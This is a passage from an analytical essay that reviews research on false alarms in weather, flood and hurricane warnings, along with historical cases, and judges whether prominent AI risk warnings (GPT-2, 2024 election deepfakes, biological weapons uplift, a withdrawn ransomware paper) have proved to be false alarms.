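Experiments with drivers have given mixed results. According to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, some simulator studies found that drivers complied less with collision warnings that often gave false alarms, while others found similar compliance regardless of the false alarm rate. In one study, drivers did better with an unreliable system than with a perfect one, because they had learned to ignore the unreliable system and so were less affected when it missed a hazard.

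People in these experiments hear many alarms in an hour and find out at once which were false, whereas residents of a town hear a few warnings a year and may never learn why one was false.

### Tornado warnings

American tornado warnings are useful to researchers because about three in four are false alarms. The National Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area before the warning expires. It doesn't tell the public afterwards which warnings were false, so people have to judge for themselves.

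Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, tested whether tornadoes kill and injure more people in places with more false alarms. They ran a regression on American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, controlling for factors such as a tornado's strength and the length of advance warning. Where the local false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher. This is the strongest field evidence for the second premise, because it concerns deaths and covers nearly two decades. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe anybody ignoring a warning. Forecasters may give more false alarms in places where tornadoes are hard to predict, and those tornadoes could be deadlier for that reason alone.

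Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed 804 people by telephone after 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010 about what they had done. They finished each round within a month so that memories were fresh. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. The study's coefficients imply that a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18 percent lower odds of taking any protective action and about 39 percent lower odds of taking shelter.

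However, the people interviewed had little idea how often warnings failed. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65 percent rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as 1 or 2, although in most areas more than half of warnings were false alarms. Their ratings did not predict what they did, and in the full regression the actual false alarm ratio did not predict their ratings. It is hard to see how people could learn from false alarms they hadn't noticed. They might copy neighbours who had noticed, or the ratio might reflect some other feature of the county that affected what people did. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result, and only 11 percent of the households in their sample took part.

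Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, did not find the same effect in a much larger sample. They ran four online surveys of more than 4,000 residents of twelve southeastern states in the summer of 2016 and matched the answers to county records. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had taken protective action. People who estimated the false-alarm ratio to be ten points higher had about 8 percent higher odds of having acted, the opposite of what happens in the fable.

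These respondents also underestimated how many warnings were false, guessing 39 percent on average when the true figure for their counties was about 87 percent. Fifty-eight percent agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to later warnings and follow directions, and 38 percent agreed that it would make them second-guess later warnings. After a false alarm, respondents mainly felt relief and gratitude, and they were no angrier than during the warning itself. Among the reasons people gave for having once ignored a warning, disbelief in its accuracy (11 percent) was much less common than the belief that the storm was no threat to them (33 percent).

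In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) studied how warning errors might lead to inaction. In a large regional survey, people who thought the warning system was inaccurate had less trust in the National Weather Service, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves in response to a hypothetical warning. The researchers then compared the answers with records of warnings and tornadoes and found that people's impressions of accuracy partly reflected the false alarms and unwarned tornadoes they had lived through. This is evidence that errors lead to distrust and distrust to inaction, but the survey measured only what people said they would do. Trust can also affect how people perceive errors. Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer, whatever the actual ratio.

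### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of "false alarm". When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define the term, 41 percent described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen. Another 35 percent described a warning given without good cause, and a few of them spoke of being lied to. About 7 percent thought of a siren test or a malfunction, and 2 percent said tornado warnings were never false alarms. A survey of how common people think false alarms are therefore partly measures how much they blame the forecaster. Officials may also record a false alarm when a tornado hits the next county, though someone who saw the damage would think the warning had been right.

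Lim and colleagues may have found no effect partly because of the region they studied. For about 30 percent of their respondents, every tornado warning in the county over five years had been false, and for most of the others the ratio was nearly as high. With so few counties where warnings were accurate, any effect would be difficult to detect. Their surprising result about perceptions could arise because people who take shelter at every warning remember more of the false alarms than people who don't.

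Japanese studies of flood warnings have produced the same puzzle. Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, surveyed 997 residents of the Kyushu region and, like the American researchers, found no relation between actual and perceived false-alarm ratios. But people who thought warnings were often false alarms were less likely to evacuate, the reverse of what Lim and colleagues found. The effect was weaker among people who were pleased or relieved when a flood didn't come. Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025), in *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties*, studied Japan's 2018 floods much as Simmons and Sutter had studied tornadoes. They found more deaths, injuries and property losses in places with higher false-alarm ratios, but not in places where warnings had more often missed floods.

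The two studies that counted casualties both found a false-alarm effect, while the surveys had mixed results. One reason to give casualty figures more weight is that they don't depend on memory or on anyone's definition of a false alarm. But they don't show whether casualties were higher because the public had become cynical about warnings or because the local hazard was hard to forecast and hard to escape.

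Even if people do respond less where false alarms are more common, they might not be discounting the warnings. A warning means a one in four chance of a tornado where 75 percent of warnings are false, but only a one in ten chance where 90 percent are. A rational resident of the second place should take each warning less seriously, just as the listener in the worked Bayesian example did. To show discounting, researchers would have to find that people respond less than the lower odds justify. None of the field studies tested this, so they measure a mixture of reasonable and unreasonable doubt. Some discounting is likely, because sheltering for half an hour is such a small burden compared with dying that a one in ten chance is still worth acting on.

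Summaries of the research therefore vary in tone. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) says that people take fewer precautions over time against hazards with a high false-alarm ratio, and that agencies can reduce the scepticism by being open. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) is less concerned, and describes the research as generally showing no loss of response as long as people understand the basis for a warning. The two are compatible if most false alarms that people understand do little harm and repeated, unexplained ones do the damage.

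False alarms from a dam siren in Carnation, Washington, seem to have weakened trust in it. One resident told Nautilus that if the siren sounded again, she would feel a rush of panic but would wait to find out whether it was real. "I just don't trust it anymore," she said. In a real flood, she could lose the minutes of warning the siren was meant to give her.

### Two hurricanes that turned north

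Hurricane evacuation costs families much more than sheltering from a tornado, so repeated false alarms ought to be especially damaging to trust in later warnings. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered nearly identical evacuations of the coast for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, but both came ashore in North Carolina instead. Less than two weeks after Fran, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter sent interviewers to the entrances of grocery and discount stores. Dow's *Repeat Response to Hurricane Evacuation Warnings* (1998) reports the results for 271 residents of Hilton Head and Myrtle Beach.

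Evacuation rose from 42 percent for Hurricane Bertha, the first false alarm, to 60 percent for Hurricane Fran. Fran was the stronger storm, so this does not show that false alarms encourage people to leave, but any discouragement was too small to outweigh the effect of Fran's greater strength. About three quarters of people either left both times or stayed both times. When asked whether they would leave for the next hurricane, 48 percent said it would depend, about a third said yes and 21 percent said no. Of those who said no, 81 percent had stayed home for both storms, and only a few gave the earlier false alarms as a reason.

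Dow concluded that false alarms had played only a minor role in decisions to leave, but that officials had lost a good deal of credibility. Between 15 and 18 percent of residents named the Weather Channel, a cable television station, as their most reliable source, while 6 to 8 percent named the governor's office. Among residents who said their decision to leave would depend on the circumstances, fewer than 2 percent said it would depend on an official order. Most cared about the storm's strength and path, and about how likely it was to hit them. The loss of credibility is less certain than the finding about false alarms, because nobody had interviewed these residents before Bertha, and they may never have considered the governor a good source of information about storms.

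If Dow is right, people can stop relying on one source and still take the danger seriously, as long as they have another. South Carolinians could see the hurricane on television. People in Carnation had only a siren, which they could check only by looking at the river.

### Fewer false alarms or stated probabilities

Forecasters can respond to false alarms by giving fewer warnings, an option Roulston and Smith considered in their analysis of the fable, or by saying how likely the danger is. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn compared these approaches in an experiment, which LeClerc describes in full in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014).

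LeClerc analysed results from 354 of the 388 students who took part, excluding those who didn't seem to be taking the task seriously or who salted every night. Each student played the manager of a road maintenance company through 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night brought a $5,000 penalty, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of frost was at least 20 percent. A computer aid advised every student on whether to salt, except those in a control group, who saw only a forecast temperature. The lowest chance of frost at which the aid recommended salting was 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent, depending on the student. Half of the advised students also saw the probability itself.

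| Aid advised salt from | False alarms | Frosts missed (of 18) | Cost per night, advice only | Cost per night, with probability | Trust (1 to 6), advice only | Trust, with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 | 2 | $1,050 | $991 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 | 6 | $1,033 | $994 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 | 11 | $1,042 | $997 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

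The costs are what each student's choices would cost on average, given the true probabilities. Students who got the most false alarms did no better than the control group, which had no advice and whose choices also cost $1,084 a night. Raising the aid's threshold from 20 to 30 percent removed eleven false alarms but saved students only about $16 a night, which could have been chance. Adding the probability without changing the threshold saved them $59 and led them to follow the advice more often. Across all the groups, students who saw probabilities trusted the forecasts modestly more.

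LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, concluded that a slightly lower false-alarm rate made no significant difference to compliance or to the quality of decisions, while a stated probability improved both. The experiment covered only false-alarm rates from 53 to 68 percent, so it doesn't show what would happen if an aid were wrong one time in ten. Warning less often also had a drawback. An aid that warned only when the chance of frost reached 40 percent missed 11 of 18 frosts, and students who had followed it would have paid the penalty each time.

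Giving probabilities seems to help with tornado warnings as well. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two experiments that compared the usual warning, an outline on a map, with five versions that gave the chance of a tornado. People understood the likelihood better and had more trust when they saw a number, although colour-coding caused several misunderstandings. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* recommends presenting eruption alerts as signs of raised risk, like fire-danger ratings, and argues that compliance suffers most when people take alerts for yes-or-no predictions that keep failing.

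Giving the probability of a rare disaster can make people take it less seriously. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, salting was worthwhile once the chance of frost reached 17 percent, but students shown a chance of 17 to 23 percent salted less than students shown only a temperature, apparently because the low number reassured them. Forecasters could instead say how much more likely an event is than usual. A one in fifty chance of heavy snow in October sounds negligible until people hear that it is many times the normal risk. LeClerc notes that relative figures can also lead people to take precautions that aren't worthwhile.

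### Swine flu and the year 2000

Weather warnings are routine and seldom politically charged. Political warnings of a rare catastrophe are more like warnings about AI, but there are too few of them for a regression, and people still disagree about what happened in those cases.

In February 1976 a young soldier died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Laboratories identified a swine virus that scientists thought was related to the one behind the pandemic of 1918. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate every American. No pandemic followed, and on 16 December officials suspended the programme because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. More than 40 million people had been vaccinated by then, and the vaccine seems to have caused about one extra case of the syndrome for every 100,000 of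 them.

The scientists' warning of a possible pandemic was sincere and reasonable, but it became exaggerated on its way to the president. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the next health secretary, found that experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic ran from about 2 to 20 percent. Yet in a memo to the White House budget office, Ford's health secretary projected that the virus would kill a million Americans that year. Neustadt and Fineberg also criticized the government for deciding to give the vaccine at the same time as it decided to make it. It could have stockpiled doses and waited to see whether the virus spread, which would have made the false alarm much less damaging.

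The campaign's failure embarrassed the government, and the head of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job over it. Its effect on later belief is less clear. In the late summer of 1976, before the vaccine had harmed anybody, only about half of Americans planned to get it, which means much of the reluctance preceded the harm. When another H1N1 virus spread from Mexico in 2009, journalists repeatedly brought up 1976, and roughly a quarter of Americans were vaccinated, but most of the vaccine arrived late and the illness was usually mild. The government ordered vaccine for much of the population, so officials had not concluded from one false alarm that the next virus was harmless. People mainly remembered from 1976 that the vaccine had hurt people, which is more a reason to fear vaccines than to doubt epidemiologists.

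People disagree about whether the year 2000 computer problem was a false alarm or an averted harm. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies around the world spent about $300 billion finding and fixing these faults. Little went wrong on 1 January. The Pentagon temporarily lost data from some spy satellites, and a laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

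Sceptics point out that Italy, Russia and South Korea made less effort and had no disaster either. Programmers reply that those countries depended less on old software and benefited from repairs that manufacturers had made elsewhere. The programmers had found real faults and watched them cause failures in tests, so the danger was real. But if countries that did much less had almost as little trouble, then predictions of city blackouts and empty shops were exaggerated, and some of the money was wasted. Even these limited conclusions depend on test records and on a comparison with countries that largely ignored the warning, and that comparison would have been impossible if every country had prepared successfully.

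### Iraq in 2003 and Ukraine in 2022

On 5 February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and had mobile laboratories for producing germs. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles. The story of the laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who admitted in 2011 that he had made it up. Many officials who repeated it believed it, but expressed far more certainty than their evidence allowed. As with the corpse factory story, both people who exaggerated and people who were mistaken had spread a fabrication.

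Nineteen years later the United States warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. On 3 February 2022 the State Department's spokesman, Ned Price, accused Russia of preparing atrocity propaganda. He told reporters that it planned to film a staged Ukrainian attack, with corpses and actors playing mourners, as a pretext for war. Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked for evidence and did not accept Price's statement as evidence. "I remember WMDs in Iraq," Lee said, and added that he also remembered hearing that Kabul would not fall. Iraq was a false alarm and Kabul was a missed event, and both damaged trust, as they do with tornado warnings.

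The secretary of state, Antony Blinken, acknowledged at the Security Council on 17 February that some people doubted the American information because earlier intelligence had proved wrong. He said he had come "not to start a war, but to prevent one". He then set out the steps he expected Russia to take, and said that if it did not invade, the United States would gladly accept the criticism. News organizations had by then reported 16 February as a likely date for the attack. Russian officials had mocked the West when that day passed quietly, but Russia invaded on 24 February.

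Lee's question and Blinken's answer are good evidence that Iraq was on people's minds, but not that it decided what governments believed. Britain had published its own false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2002, yet it gave the same warning as Washington. France and Germany, which had opposed the Iraq war, were more doubtful. But General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later explained that French intelligence had expected the conquest of Ukraine to do Russia too much damage, which was a judgment about Russia rather than about American honesty. President Volodymyr Zelensky complained in January that talk of imminent war was spreading panic and hurting Ukraine's economy, which he would have had reason to worry about even if he fully believed the warnings.

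As in 1942, the old falsehood gave doubters something to cite and probably added to doubts that had other causes. This time the doubt ended sooner, because Russia invaded three weeks after Lee's question and people no longer had to rely on Price's word. European governments had helped to prepare sanctions while they were still sceptical.

### From the weather to AI

The findings of the laboratory and tornado studies depend on people receiving repeated warnings. The counties that Lim and colleagues studied had an average of about thirteen tornado warnings each in five years, and one warning in four nationwide comes true, which reminds people that tornadoes are real. Some AI misuse is similar. For example, fraud with cloned voices is common enough for people to hear both true and false warnings of it. But no one has lived through an AI catastrophe, so people who hear many warnings of one will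 have seen none come true. Those warnings are more like the Carnation siren than like tornado warnings.

Tornado warnings also expire within the hour. If nothing has happened by then, people feel relieved, and in Kyushu such feelings were associated with a smaller false-alarm effect. A warning that AI could someday help build a biological weapon has no end date, so its listeners may never feel that the danger has passed and may only grow tired of hearing about it. They will also have trouble judging how often AI warnings are wrong. Even with tornadoes, which leave wreckage and official records, people's estimates of how often warnings were wrong were almost unrelated to the actual rate. People's impressions of AI warnings will therefore probably depend more on whom they trust and what they read than on how many warnings were wrong.

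Official tornado warnings in the United States come from one agency, the National Weather Service, while warnings about AI come from companies, academics, campaigners and officials who contradict one another in public. This could limit the damage from a false alarm, because people who stop trusting one source can turn to another, as the South Carolinians turned to the Weather Channel. But the Weather Channel could show them a hurricane, whereas few people can check whether a model can design a virus. If people also can't tell the sources of AI warnings apart, they may blame all of them for one person's mistake.

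Going down to the basement also takes little effort, and each household decides for itself. A hospital can respond to an AI warning almost as easily by updating its software. Delaying a model or restricting who may use it costs companies a lot of money, and someone has to impose it on people who don't believe the warning. Swine flu is a closer precedent for these measures. It suggests that people will blame those who gave the warning for longer if a precaution does harm than if the forecast is wrong. A false alarm does less harm when people can respond in stages, as the government could have done by stockpiling vaccine.

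Stating probabilities is the remedy with the best experimental support, but it won't carry over to every warning about AI. LeClerc's students saw probabilities that meteorologists had calculated from real forecasts and temperatures, and over 60 nights they could see that frost followed a 30 percent forecast about three times in ten. A bank could similarly calculate the risk of AI-assisted fraud from its own records. Someone who puts the chance of an AI-made pandemic at 5 percent has no such records, and listeners can't check the estimate against repeated outcomes.

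## Which AI warnings have been false alarms

The third premise of the argument is that AI warnings have failed in a way that should damage somebody's credibility. Nobody can calculate a false-alarm ratio for AI, but prominent warnings can be checked individually by comparing what the speaker actually claimed with what happened. Whether the premise holds depends on the results.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a page or more of coherent English, but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and named four: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam or phishing. It gave no probability or date for any of them. OpenAI called withholding the full model an experiment and wrote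 that it was not sure the decision was right.

OpenAI hedged its warning heavily when it announced GPT-2. People often recall that it called the model "too dangerous" to release, but those words are not in the announcement.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. By then it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it conceded that it could not know of every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, which showed that extremists could do the same, though apparently few did.

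The nine-month delay doesn't seem to be what averted the harm. As with the year 2000 problem, it helps to look at people who didn't take the precaution. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model by August, and some of them were less cautious about releasing it. From November anyone could download the original. If the delay had been preventing a flood of machine-written fakes, the flood should have come in 2020. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that people feared this before the American election of 2020 and that it didn't happen.

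The warning was a false alarm about GPT-2, but it did little harm, since it only delayed by a few months a model that few people needed. OpenAI's forecast about language models in general has been more accurate. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that by 2026 political campaigns and covert influence operations were reportedly using AI to hold text conversations with voters. Someone who concluded from GPT-2 that machine-written text was harmless made the same mistake as Scott Alexander's patient, who assumed that every later dose would be safe because the first one was.

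### The 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk, and said that AI was amplifying distorted information that "could destabilize societies". A more specific fear, that AI fakes would swing elections, appeared in many headlines that year. Hardly anyone gave a probability, but because the elections had dates, this is one of the few AI warnings that people can check against what happened.

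The warning seemed to come true that same month, when voters in New Hampshire got a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice asked them not to vote in the primary. PolitiFact reports that a New Orleans street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for a dollar, and that the political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine. It adds that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it.

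Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 uses of AI that the magazine WIRED had recorded in elections around the world that year. In 39 of them, nobody was trying to deceive anyone. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI clone of it to read out what he typed. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated what it would have cost to make something similar without AI, by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, and the estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars. One video in the database turned out to show a hired actor and use no AI.

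Old-fashioned fakes were much more common than AI-generated ones. In the United States, the News Literacy Project found seven times as many "cheap fakes" as AI-generated ones. One cheap fake was a video of Kamala Harris that someone had slowed down to make her sound drunk or ill. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than twenty to one. VICE reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found only 27 AI-generated items that went viral during the year's European elections, and that the people who saw them mostly agreed with them already.

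These counts include only what somebody noticed, and a similar list by the German Marshall Fund, which began a few months earlier, has 133 entries. They also don't measure how many votes a fake changed. Kapoor and Narayanan had publicly predicted that there would be no "misinformation apocalypse", so they were judging their own forecast. But even if WIRED had missed nine out of every ten deceptive fakes, the true total would be about 390 in a year when much of the world voted. The security expert Bruce Schneier also told PolitiFact that AI had not driven either of the two big falsehoods in the last weeks of the American campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief.

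Precautions may have prevented some fakes. A $6 million fine probably discourages imitators, and Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering election questions late in the American campaign. But I doubt that precautions explain much of the result, because the people who wanted to spread falsehoods did so by other means. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that getting a fake in front of people who are ready to believe it has always been harder than making one, and AI did little to help with that.

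The warning that AI fakes would swing the 2024 elections was therefore a false alarm. The World Economic Forum's ranking is harder to fault, since it covered misinformation of every kind, and there was plenty of that. But Tech Brew (2024) quotes a researcher at the Turing Institute as writing that AI was "undermining trust in the wider democratic system". The alarm itself may have contributed to this loss of trust. *Don't Panic Yet*, a Knight Institute paper on AI and elections, argues that alarmist talk about AI could reduce people's trust in democracy.

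### Persuasion experiments in 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan didn't think better technology would make a difference. Two large experiments in 2026 tested a similar claim, and their results at first seem to conflict.

Hackenburg and colleagues had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a human or an AI for about 15 minutes, and rate it again. The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the topics, done paid research and stood to win up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did, largely because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since been coached. In a separate study, AI was more than three times as effective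 as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

The participants in those studies had agreed to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied how a chatbot could affect people who were just using it. They built one, let 3,160 people get used to it for four weeks, and then for eight weeks had it argue covertly with some of them about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody. It could mention the subject only when it fit naturally into a conversation.

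Openings were rare, and after five weeks only a third of the people in the covert group had come across the subject. The researchers then added an economics story and some suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40 percent still never came across it. The campaign moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which was within the margin of error. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end moved support among other participants by 21 points.

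Velez and colleagues confirm that AI is very persuasive when people argue with it, but they also find that people seldom do so unprompted. A campaign that got millions of voters into such conversations could have a large effect, but nobody has shown that a campaign can do this. A company that secretly adjusted its own chatbot might shift opinion by about a point, which has been enough to decide some elections. But the researchers chose basic income because they expected people's views on it to be easy to shift, and a voter's choice of party is probably harder to change.

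Both experiments are relevant to a newer warning, that chatbots will change many voters' minds, which is still undecided. Neither experiment involved a faked video or a cloned voice, so neither shows that the warnings of 2024 were right.

### Biological weapons

Dario Amodei co-wrote OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement and later co-founded Anthropic. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that chatbots could already supply, incompletely and unreliably, some of the knowledge for making biological weapons that is hard to find in textbooks. He saw a substantial risk that they could supply all of it within two or three years unless someone put safeguards in place. He gave no percentage, but his time range ended in mid-2026.

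Other evidence from 2023 was weak. MIT researchers described a classroom exercise in which students with no scientific training questioned chatbots about pandemics for an hour and got alarming answers. But the exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it couldn't show that the chatbots had added anything.

Two trials published in January 2024 tested whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. The RAND Corporation had small teams plan an attack, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet, and expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI gave 50 biologists and 50 students research questions on the subject. Those with GPT-4 scored less than one point higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, a difference that could have been due to chance.

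These results counted against anyone who said that the chatbots of 2023 were already a serious help to terrorists. Amodei had been talking about the models of 2025 and 2026, which were much better, so the results did not count against him. In April 2025 researchers reported that OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on a test about laboratory problems. A month later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological misuse, because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help. In Anthropic's own small trial, people who used the model scored about two and a half times as high on a planning task as people with only the internet. OpenAI took a similar step that July. Both companies called these steps precautions and said they had no proof of danger.

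People who know how to do a laboratory task may still be unable to carry it out. In the summer of 2025, the research organization Active Site put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks and gave them harmless tasks like those virologists do. About 5 percent of those with AI finished the core series of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those without it. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, and the researchers' best overall estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range was wide, from AI modestly reducing the chance of success to more than doubling it. The models tested are now more than a year out of date.

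Amodei's forecast looks about half right. On written tests, AI came to supply much of the missing knowledge within the time he gave, but there is no good evidence that it lets a beginner carry out the work. No large-scale biological attack has followed, although we can learn little from that. Such attacks were extremely rare before chatbots, and Amodei's warning applied only if nobody added safeguards, which the leading companies then did. If the safeguards stopped someone, the public would probably never hear of it. It is not yet clear whether the warning was a false alarm or the harm was averted.

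### The withdrawn ransomware paper

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from MIT's Sloan School of Management and the security company Safe Security, said that AI had driven 80 percent of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock up or steal an organization's data and demand money for it. Unlike the other warnings, this claim was about the past, so outsiders could check it straight away.

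The paper attributed 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks, or 80.83 percent, to "AI-enabled" criminals. The attacks it lists for eight gangs add up to exactly 2,272, including 815 by LockBit, the largest. The calculation therefore counted all of a gang's attacks as AI attacks if the researchers believed that the gang used AI for anything, even editing a single email.

Even the evidence that the gangs used AI was thin. For Akira, with 314 attacks, the paper cites a web page whose headline describes the gang as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", a forecast about a later year. For FunkSec it cites a security firm's report on the gang's use of AI, which is more relevant, but FunkSec carried out only 74 of the attacks. Counting FunkSec alone would have given 2.6 percent. The paper also lists WannaCry and NotPetya, two 2017 outbreaks that had nothing to do with AI, as examples of AI-powered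 attacks.

Security researchers were scathing. Kevin Beaumont, who tracks many of these gangs, called the findings "almost complete nonsense", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). MIT Sloan took the paper down and said it was being updated. Michael Siegel, one of the authors, replied that the paper's main points were that criminals were using AI more and that someone should find a way to measure this. Techzine reports that two MIT professors sat on the board of Safe Security, which was funding the collaboration.

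Of these cases, this one is the most like the corpse factory story. The 1917 falsehood depended on how one word was translated, and this one depended on turning "attacks by gangs that use AI" into "AI-driven attacks". News outlets repeated both, and both served the interests of people who helped to publish them. But the attacks that Siegel and colleagues counted were real, though the paper badly exaggerated AI's role in them, and nobody has shown that they knew their figure was wrong. MIT withdrew the paper within the year, whereas the British government took eight years to disown the corpse factory story.

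A similar number soon appeared again in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026), published that October. It came from a survey by Semperis (2026), which sells protection against such attacks. The figure is the share of surveyed victims who reported that criminals had used AI against them, though the headline presents it as a share of attacks. Victims often have no way of knowing whether a person or a model wrote the email that fooled them.

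A month later Bob McArdle, who studies cybercrime for the security company TrendAI, told a conference in Dublin that ransomware had been "pretty stagnant and boring" for the past couple of years. Coker (2026), in *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years*, reports that gangs have mostly used AI to work faster, such as by picking out the most valuable files or handling the first stage of a negotiation. McArdle expects AI to transform the business in 2027, so people will be able to check his forecast in about a year. I would give more weight to his description of the past two years, because his employer would gain if customers believed the forecast but gains nothing from his calling those years boring. If he's right about both, the working paper described a change that had hardly begun as if it had already happened.

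### Predictions of catastrophe

Critics also make the broader charge that AI safety advocates keep predicting catastrophe, mostly from loss of control, and that it never comes. At a New York Times conference in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said people were starting to discount the predictions because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world".

Soon afterwards, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people worry about AI risk, looked for the failed predictions. The writer checked five published accusations, including one by Roose, and found that none cited a specific prediction that had proved false. Some treated calls for regulation as predictions. The 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development, for example, gave no date for a disaster. The writer then asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe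 that had failed, and judged that none of the replies contained one.

The writer did concede some mistakes. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict rules for AI models trained with at least 10^23 computing operations, including a pause for any that their developers could not prove "absolutely trustworthy". Meta had already released a model above that level for anyone to download, and nothing terrible had come of it. The writer thought the threshold was too low but insisted that a proposed rule is not a prediction. That is partly fair, since a speed limit outside a school doesn't predict that a child will die there this week. But demanding a pause at a given level makes little sense unless one thinks that models at that level might be dangerous, and people have now used far larger ones for years. Such low thresholds are evidence of poor judgment, even if they are not failed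 forecasts.

The campaign group StopAI apparently went further. Someone told the writer that the group once claimed every model above the same level risked sudden human extinction, demanded that companies delete them all, and later removed the claim from its website. The writer could not confirm this but considered it the clearest example of crying wolf. If the account is accurate, StopAI exaggerated how near the danger was.

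A search by Twitter request can't prove much. The writer admitted to thinking the charge weak before starting, setting a high bar for what would count, and having followers who mostly agreed. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request. In the comments, one AI safety researcher complained that a popular account had made his laboratory experiment sound like a real escape attempt. A second reader replied that the account had quoted him almost word for word, and a third argued that it was misleading to leave out how the researchers had set up the experiment. People on the same side disagreed about even one post, so an audit needs judges from both sides and a fixed sample of old statements. I find the five accusations more informative than the Twitter request, because the accusers wanted to show that the advocates had been wrong and a single failed prediction would have helped them a great deal.

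### Warnings without a date

The critics reasonably answer that nobody can find a failed prediction because most of the predictions cannot fail. Someone who says that AI will kill everyone, but not when, can keep saying it indefinitely. Eliezer Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to give dates, and the writer on the Effective Altruism Forum said this might be either to his credit or "a ginormous cop-out".

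A warning that AI will be deadly some day predicts a 2026 without disaster about as strongly as the opposite view does. By Bayes' rule, such a year should therefore make the warning neither more nor less credible. The warning has no track record and can be judged only on its argument, which most listeners aren't equipped to evaluate. Critics are right that this is a serious defect, but they can't also say that the same warning has already been proved wrong.

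Many warnings have a rough date. In 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can say before 2043 that he was wrong. Listeners can adjust their estimates sooner. Suppose that in 2023 someone put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2043 at 50 percent, spread evenly over the 20 years. Three years without a catastrophe should lower that estimate to 46 percent. If the risk rises as AI improves, the estimate should fall by less.

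The writer on the forum went further than most by accepting a deadline. The writer said it would be fair to conclude that the safety movement cried wolf if AI capable of taking power from humanity has not appeared within about ten years (by 2035).

### How many resemble the stories of 1917

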